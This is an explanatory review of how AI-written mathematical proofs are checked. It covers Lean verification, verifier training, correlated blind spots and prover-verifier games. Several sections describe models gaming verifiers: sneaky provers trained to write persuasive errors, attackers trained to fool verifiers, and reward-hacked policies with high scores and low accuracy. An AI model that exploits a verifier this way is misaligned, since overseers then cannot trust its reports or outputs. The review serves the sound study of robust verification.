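By October, models were producing proofs faster than people could check them. OpenAI released 722 papers with full or partial solutions to 372 problems, and Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* notes that many had not been independently verified.

Confidence in the most prominent claims has come from Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. On 10 November, five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang-Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well founded. They checked that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is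 trustworthy*. Ten days later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had worked with Claude, released 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. But at the end of November, mathematicians still had no readable account of the argument, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

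A Lean check also doesn't cover the accompanying paper. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the code for OpenAI's solution to another famous problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, doesn't match the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader or a learned verifier still has to check the written proof before anyone relies on it.

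### A strong verifier and no sneaky prover

DeepSeek's training resembles the prover-verifier game because each new verifier learns from the latest generator's mistakes. But Kirchner and colleagues kept their verifier much smaller than the prover so that it would have to rely on clear steps. DeepSeek's verifier is as large as the generator, and in each round the generator starts from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that can both write and check proofs. DeepSeek keeps verification ahead of generation by using more computation for checking.

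It makes sense to use a strong verifier for difficult proofs. Kong and colleagues compared how well models wrote and judged proofs for 31 problems. Models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings). Proof-writing skill had a correlation of only 0.21 with overall judging skill, partly because some weak writers accepted nearly everything and some strong ones, such as GPT-5.5, rejected many valid proofs.

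Nothing in DeepSeek's training specifically rewards a proof for being easy to read. The marking scheme penalises omitted details, which may help, but a capable verifier can fill in missing steps that would stop a human reader. Shao and colleagues didn't test how quickly or accurately people could check the proofs.

DeepSeek's training also has no sneaky prover. The generator is rewarded according to the verifier's score, so an error that the verifier misses earns as much as a correct argument. This creates some pressure to exploit the verifier, as in the iterative Goodharting that Kirchner and colleagues tried in their pilot, but it doesn't produce a deliberate search for persuasive errors. Once experts stop labelling, new training data may never reveal the errors that the verifier accepts. The contest results measure how the verifier handles honest attempts, so they provide little evidence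 of its soundness against a model trained to deceive it.

### Do related models miss the same errors?

When the generator and verifier share weights, the verifier may accept a false lemma because of the same error that led the generator to write it.

Repeated checks can't remove errors that the verifier always misses. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by letting the chance of accepting a wrong solution vary between solutions, instead of giving the verifier a single error rate. Suppose 90 of 100 candidate proofs are wrong, and the verifier accepts every correct proof. It never notices the errors in 5% of the wrong proofs and catches each of the others half the time. Requiring 64 approvals eliminates practically all the wrong proofs with detectable errors, but the other 4.5 remain alongside the 10 correct proofs. Only 69% of the accepted proofs are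 then right, and further checks don't improve this figure. If every wrong proof instead had the average chance of approval, 52.5%, and the checks were independent, practically none would pass all 64.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, looked for shared errors in 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models solved problems from nine datasets, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and judged solutions to them. The researchers measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's ordinary accuracy. That share is the highest accuracy that repeated sampling can reach with the verifier.

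Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from other model families. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Training two Qwen families to reason made them better at solving problems and at judging other families' solutions, but also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

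Shared blind spots may not explain all of this pattern. A strong model's own mistakes come mostly from hard problems, while the solvers in other families include weaker models whose errors are more obvious. A strong solver also has less room to improve. And Qwen3 already checked itself in 96% of its solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so a second check had less to add. There is more direct evidence for shared blind spots: the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers, even across families. Lu and colleagues recommend choosing a verifier that "thinks differently" from the solver.

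DeepSeek's contest results show no sign of a large blind spot. The model fully solved 20 of the 24 problems, with proofs that had passed all 64 analyses, and it typically identified the real faults in its attempts at the other four. But 24 problems are too few to rule out rare shared errors, and research problems may expose more of them. A useful test would be for experts to grade a large sample of proofs that passed every check, and then to count how many of the wrong ones a verifier from another model family catches.

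### Learning to solve by learning to judge

Two studies from 2026 examined self-verification in smaller models, using problems with known answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 updates each. One copy of each model earned rewards for solving problems. Another earned them only for judging its own answers, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers in each batch. A third alternated between the two tasks. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and average response length.

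| Model size (parameters) | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and their responses were shorter. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to better recognition of errors, which reduces unnecessary rechecking. One possible reason for the gain in accuracy is that a model can judge an answer by solving the problem again and comparing results, so rewarding correct judgments would also reward correct solving.

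The averages include some losses. The 7-billion-parameter judge did better on MATH (74.7% against 70.9%) but worse on a 2025 competition (11.7% against 18.1%). The claim that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge solutions also looks weaker at that size. When the models judged another model's solutions, training to solve raised the largest model's accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, close to the 69.5% it reached with training to judge. For the smallest model, training to judge raised accuracy from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training to solve made almost no difference.

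*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reduced the compute needed for such training by having the model write its solution and its verdict in one response. A correct answer with a correct verdict earns 1, a correct answer with a wrong verdict earns 0.5, and a wrong answer with a correct verdict earns 0.25. Anything else earns nothing. The method took 98 to 244 GPU-hours for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, compared with 192 to 384 for RISE, an earlier method that generates verdicts separately. For the largest model, its average accuracy was 44.1%, 1.2 points higher than RISE's, and its verdicts were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 69.2% for RISE.

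The researchers also periodically reset the reference model used in the KL penalty. This let the model being trained move further from its starting point without a growing penalty, which improved the verdicts by 1.7 to 6.2 points.

Early in training, the models called nearly every answer correct. Their verdicts became more accurate only because more of their answers were correct, which Pan and colleagues call free-riding. The reward encourages some of this optimism. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is p for the verdict "correct" and 0.25 + 0.25p for "incorrect", so the reward for "correct" is higher whenever p is above one third.

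A model that fails most problems can also get a high verdict score by calling every answer wrong. On a 2024 competition, the smallest FABSVer model solved 4.6% of the problems and judged its own answers correctly 91.7% of the time, but calling them all wrong would have scored 95.4%. Across all five benchmarks, the model averaged 79.8%, and calling every answer wrong would have averaged 73.4%. The largest model averaged less, 73.7%, but calling all its answers wrong would have averaged only 55.9%, so its score is better evidence that it could recognise its own mistakes.

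## How the game relates to ranking and search

Ranking, tree search and reinforcement learning all start from a model's existing probabilities and shift them towards outputs that a verifier scores highly. The same formula describes this shift in each case. All three methods treat the verifier as fixed, whereas a prover-verifier game also retrains it.

### One formula for three methods

Let π₀(z) be the probability that the starting model writes solution z, and v(z) the verifier's score for it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for a new distribution π that maximises

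E[v(z)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is the price of moving away from the starting model. The best choice is

π*(z) = π₀(z) × exp(v(z)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for v(z) and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. The same form is called the Boltzmann distribution in physics. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory papers from 2005 and 2007 and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

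As β falls, the verifier's score counts for more. Suppose, for example, that 20% of a model's solutions are correct and score 0.8, 79.9% contain ordinary errors and score 0.2, and 0.1% contain a persuasive error and score 1.

| β | Correct | Ordinary errors | Persuasive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 20.0% | 79.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | 16.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| 0.05 | 78.6% | under 0.1% | 21.4% |
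| 0.02 | 0.9% | under 0.1% | 99.1% |

Accuracy rises while selection mainly removes ordinary errors, then collapses as selection increasingly picks persuasive ones. This overoptimization can also arise when a developer uses the same verifier twice. Training with β = 0.1 and then selecting with β = 0.1 multiplies the two exponentials, which has the same effect as β = 0.05. Either stage alone would give 95.5% accuracy, but together they give 78.6%.

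### Reweighting solutions, steps or the model

Ranking reweights finished solutions and leaves the model unchanged. Soft best-of-n picks one of n solutions with probability proportional to exp(v/β), and its output distribution approaches π* as n grows. Ordinary best-of-n also fits the formula for π*. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the two using the density given earlier, n·uⁿ⁻¹ for a solution at rank u. Since uⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n − 1) log u), best-of-n produces exactly π* if log u replaces the score and β is 1/(n − 1). Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-n, so a persuasive error that scores 0.81 in the example does as much harm as one that scores 1.

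Ordinary best-of-n moves slightly further from the starting model than is necessary to raise the average rank. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, which brings the divergence to within 0.007 nats of the minimum. Changing the selection rule doesn't make up for a poor verifier. When *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting of 8,192 finished responses per prompt, quality still grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the amount of verifier training data.

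Tree search reweights the steps of a solution. Let W(y) be the average of exp(v/β) over the starting model's completions of a partial solution y. Sampling each step with probability proportional to the model's probability for that step times the W of the resulting partial solution produces exactly π*. W is unknown in practice, so a process verifier has to estimate it, and its errors can compound over many steps. A step can be as small as one token. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025), a verifier filters the tokens of a frozen 7-billion-parameter coding model based on the model's internal state, and the method backtracks after rejections.

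Search can shift a model's output distribution much further than ranking can while generating the same amount of text. If each solution has ten steps, choosing the best of five whole solutions shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of at most 0.81 nats. Choosing the best of five candidates at each step also generates five solutions' worth of text, but the divergences add up to as much as 8.1 nats. Best-of-n would need about 9,000 solutions to shift the distribution that far. A verifier that is safe for ranking a handful of solutions may therefore fail when used for search, even if the search generates no more text.

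Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. With a KL penalty it aims for π*, though a real network with limited training only approximates it.

The methods also differ in when they use compute. Ranking 16 solutions means writing 15 extra ones for every problem, and search writes and scores extra candidates at every step. Reinforcement learning uses most of its compute during training. If a training run takes as much compute as writing 10 million solutions, ranking 16 solutions per problem will have used more after about 670,000 problems, ignoring the compute used for scoring. But a new verifier can improve ranking or search immediately, while a model that has learned to exploit the old verifier has to be retrained.

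A game increases the compute needed to train the verifier but not the compute needed to use it. Juneja and colleagues used 72 GPU-hours for their adversarial training, compared with 60 for a verifier trained on data from tree search.

### Why a game might allow deeper search

Suppose retraining on a sneaky prover's solutions lowers the score of the persuasive errors in the table from 1 to 0.2. Almost every solution selected at β = 0.02 is then correct. But if one solution in a million contains a different error that still scores 1, accuracy is about 90% at β = 0.02 and 0.04% at β = 0.01. Retraining therefore allows stronger selection, but accuracy still collapses once selection is strong enough.

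The argument that a game-trained verifier should withstand deeper search has four premises:

1. Deeper search fails because it finds wrong solutions that the verifier overrates.
2. The sneaky prover finds the same errors that search would find.
3. Retraining lowers the scores of these errors without causing comparable damage elsewhere.
4. The improvement applies to partial solutions as well as finished ones, if the search scores steps.

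Good evidence shows that verifiers overrate wrong solutions when models are trained to maximize their scores. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models on the scores of ordinary process verifiers and obtained scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. But search can also fail because the verifier scores a good step too low. Yu and colleagues traced most failed beam searches to the verifier dropping every viable candidate, which either kind of mistake could have caused. A sneaky prover exposes only wrong solutions that the verifier overrates. The helpful prover's solutions may teach the verifier to accept good reasoning, but only the kind that the helpful prover writes.

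It is less clear that a sneaky prover finds the errors that search would find. Search selects from the mistakes an ordinary generator makes when trying to solve a problem, whereas a sneaky prover writes errors on purpose and may never attempt some kinds. The verifier that Juneja and colleagues trained accepted a proof that applied Jensen's inequality, a result about concave functions, to a function that is concave only between 0 and √3, although the variables in the problem could be larger. The researchers suspect that their error-writing generator rarely wrote proofs that violated a theorem's conditions, so the verifier had little chance to learn about such errors. Larger models gave better results, and enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the verifier, which suggests that the range of errors matters.

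### Attacking the retrained verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether retraining makes a verifier harder to fool. They trained attackers, which shared no weights with the helpful prover, against verifiers of several sizes taken from five rounds of the game. Each attacker's reward was either one of the two used in the game, SRC and CGC, or the verifier's score alone.

An attack with SRC or CGC succeeded when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones from the same round. An attack with the score-only reward succeeded when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

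Attackers generally needed more updates to break verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to break. For verifiers with 1/100 of the prover's compute, no attack of up to 8,000 updates succeeded after round 0. With 1/1,000 of the compute, SRC and score-only attacks kept succeeding until round 4. Training with one reward therefore gave some protection against attackers with other rewards. The researchers acknowledge that the attacks are far from complete, and an attack that fails within 8,000 updates might succeed with more.

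These tests also compare average scores, while search selects the highest-scoring solutions. Suppose an attacker's wrong solutions mostly score 0.2, but one in 100 scores 1. Their average is 0.208, so the attack fails if the helpful prover's correct solutions average 0.8. But best-of-n would choose the wrong solution that scores 1. The number of updates needed for a successful attack is therefore only indirect evidence of how a verifier would perform in a long search.

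### Best-of-n with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

A second test by Kirchner and colleagues is closer to practical ranking. They had each round's helpful prover generate up to 2,560 solutions per test problem. For each sample size n, they gave that round's verifier n/2 correct and n/2 wrong solutions and checked whether it scored a correct one highest. The verifier's accuracy on this balanced best-of-n test rose over the rounds.

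The even split between correct and incorrect solutions prevents a better prover from making its verifier look better. Without it, if one prover solves 40% of problems and another solves 60%, a random pick would be right 40% of the time with the first and 60% with the second. With the split, a random pick is right half the time for both.

But the split also removes much of what makes ranking difficult. There is always a correct solution, so the test doesn't measure coverage. It leaves out problems with fewer than n/2 correct or n/2 wrong solutions, which for large n excludes many problems that the prover almost always or almost never solves. It also limits how many wrong solutions could receive an inflated score. Suppose each wrong solution has a 1% chance of outscoring every correct one. The verifier then picks a correct solution 92% of the time when there are eight correct and eight wrong,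 but only 61% of the time when there are one correct and 49 wrong, as on a hard problem.

The prover and verifier also both change each round, so the improvement could come from a more robust verifier, solutions that are easier to judge, or both. Testing every round's verifier on the same set of solutions would separate these explanations.

### Rewarding the verifier's score alone

Iterative Goodharting is the closest of these training schemes to ranking and search because its only reward is the verifier's score. With a KL penalty, its ideal result is π*. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%. They then sampled equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from checkpoints throughout the round and added them to the next verifier's training data.

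The prover generally needed more updates to reach this point in later rounds, though one verifier size showed some decline. Verifiers with between 3/1,000 and 1/100 of the prover's compute gained the most. Balanced best-of-n accuracy also rose for the one size the researchers report. Resistance to SRC and CGC attackers improved only in some cases. So retraining can delay overoptimization even without a sneaky role, although the flawed pilot described earlier found no clear benefit for human readers.

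A score-only prover also gives the verifier few new errors to learn from once correct solutions receive the highest scores, because it can then earn its reward by solving the problem. A sneaky prover must still produce a wrong answer, so it keeps generating errors even after the verifier becomes hard to fool.

### What retraining can break

A verifier could become harder to fool just by rejecting more solutions. In *SPC*, Chen and colleagues report how retraining a step-judging critic shifted the balance between detecting errors and accepting correct steps. On steps from PRM800K, the first round of retraining raised the critic's detection of errors from 74.2% to 86.1% but lowered its acceptance of correct steps from 67.8% to 59.4%. After the second round, it detected 76.9% of errors and accepted 74.8% of correct steps. On DeltaBench, which includes long chains of thought, the first round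 instead raised acceptance of correct steps from 45.9% to 68.4% and lowered detection of errors from 64.0% to 49.3%.

More rounds can also make a verifier worse. Before Chen and colleagues switched to more evenly matched players, the updated sneaky generator fooled the updated critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on that game lowered the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%.

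Another gap in the argument is that a verifier trained on finished solutions may not score partial ones well. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier to score finished solutions, so their results are more relevant to ranking than to tree search. A process verifier trained in a game avoids this problem because it learns to judge individual steps, but it still needs to be tested in a search.

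*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) studies what a diverse, indexed archive of failures can add to an audit. Such an archive could reveal kinds of error that a single sneaky prover never tried. The paper does not treat adversarial training alone as evidence of robustness.

### Adversarially trained verifiers in search

Chen and colleagues and Juneja and colleagues both used their verifiers to guide generation. In Chen and colleagues' method, the generator writes one step at a time and its verifier, a critic, judges each step. If the critic rejects a step, the generator tries again, up to five times. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems, and each vote combines five solutions. The comparison verifier was trained on PRM800K without a game.

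| Generator | Unaided | Critic | Plain vote | Vote with comparison verifier | Vote with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0% | 54.5% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.0% | 83.0% | 82.0% | 84.6% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.7% | 92.3% | 92.2% | 91.8% | 94.0% |

The critic helped all three generators, including one that writes long chains of thought. It beat the comparison verifier by 3 to 12 problems out of 500. On the 2024 AIME competition, guidance raised Qwen's accuracy from 14.4% to 17.7% but lowered the long-reasoning model's from 53.8% to 52.6%.

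The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the game. The critic intervened during generation, whereas the other verifiers normally score finished solutions. The researchers compared critics from different rounds on error detection but not in search, so the first critic, which had not yet played the game, might have guided the generators almost as well.

The search by Juneja and colleagues also allowed at most five samples per step, a limit they didn't vary. Separately, they used their verifier's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. This raised a 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 83.0% when the reward came from a verifier trained on tree-search data and 80.0% when it was based on final answers. The result is encouraging because training on a verifier's score went so badly for Tiwari and colleagues, but the two experiments used different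 models and problems. Juneja and colleagues report accuracy only at the end of training, so it isn't clear whether more training would have led to overoptimization.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test the central claim directly. A direct test would involve pairing verifiers from successive rounds of a game with the same generator, and increasing the amount of search for each until accuracy stops rising. If the argument is right, verifiers from later rounds should allow more search before accuracy stops rising.

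### Search results as training data

Search can also supply training data. In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) used Monte Carlo tree search during the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained on problems the model solved less than 25% of the time, and used the known answers, not a learned verifier, to mark each finished path as correct or incorrect. They then assigned credit or blame to the steps on the selected path, with more for later steps. In a correct path of 20 steps, for example, step 5 initially gets a credit of 0.25 and step 20 gets 1. They stored correct paths to avoid searching for them again.

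Fifty updates of search-based training raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 61.70% to 62.95% and took 330 GPU-hours. Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning for 1,875 updates took 1,883 GPU-hours and reached 62.02%. The gain from search-based training was small and depended on the details of the method, since the simplest version lowered accuracy to 60.27%.

When a search found no correct path, Wu and colleagues trained the model on the wrong path it had been most confident in. The model trained this way scored 62.95%, compared with 62.09% when they used a random wrong path and 61.90% when they used the least confident one. They conclude that confident mistakes reveal systematic errors.

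*DeepSearch* trains the generator, but a similar method could improve a verifier. Ranking and search already produce wrong solutions with high scores, and adding these to the verifier's training data would take no extra sampling. Lightman and colleagues did much the same by asking people to label wrong solutions that their verifier rated highly, and DeepSeekMath-V2 retrained its verifier on its latest generator's proofs. Someone still has to identify the wrong solutions, using known answers, expert marks or another check.

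These samples take less compute than training a sneaky prover, but they contain only errors that the generator makes reasonably often. If an error appears once in a million solutions, drawing 100 solutions to each of 8,000 problems has about a 55% chance of producing it at least once. Once a sneaky prover has produced the error, reinforcement learning could make it common, giving the verifier many examples to learn from. A practical compromise would be to collect high-scoring mistakes from ordinary use, and to train a sneaky prover when these become too rare to improve the verifier.
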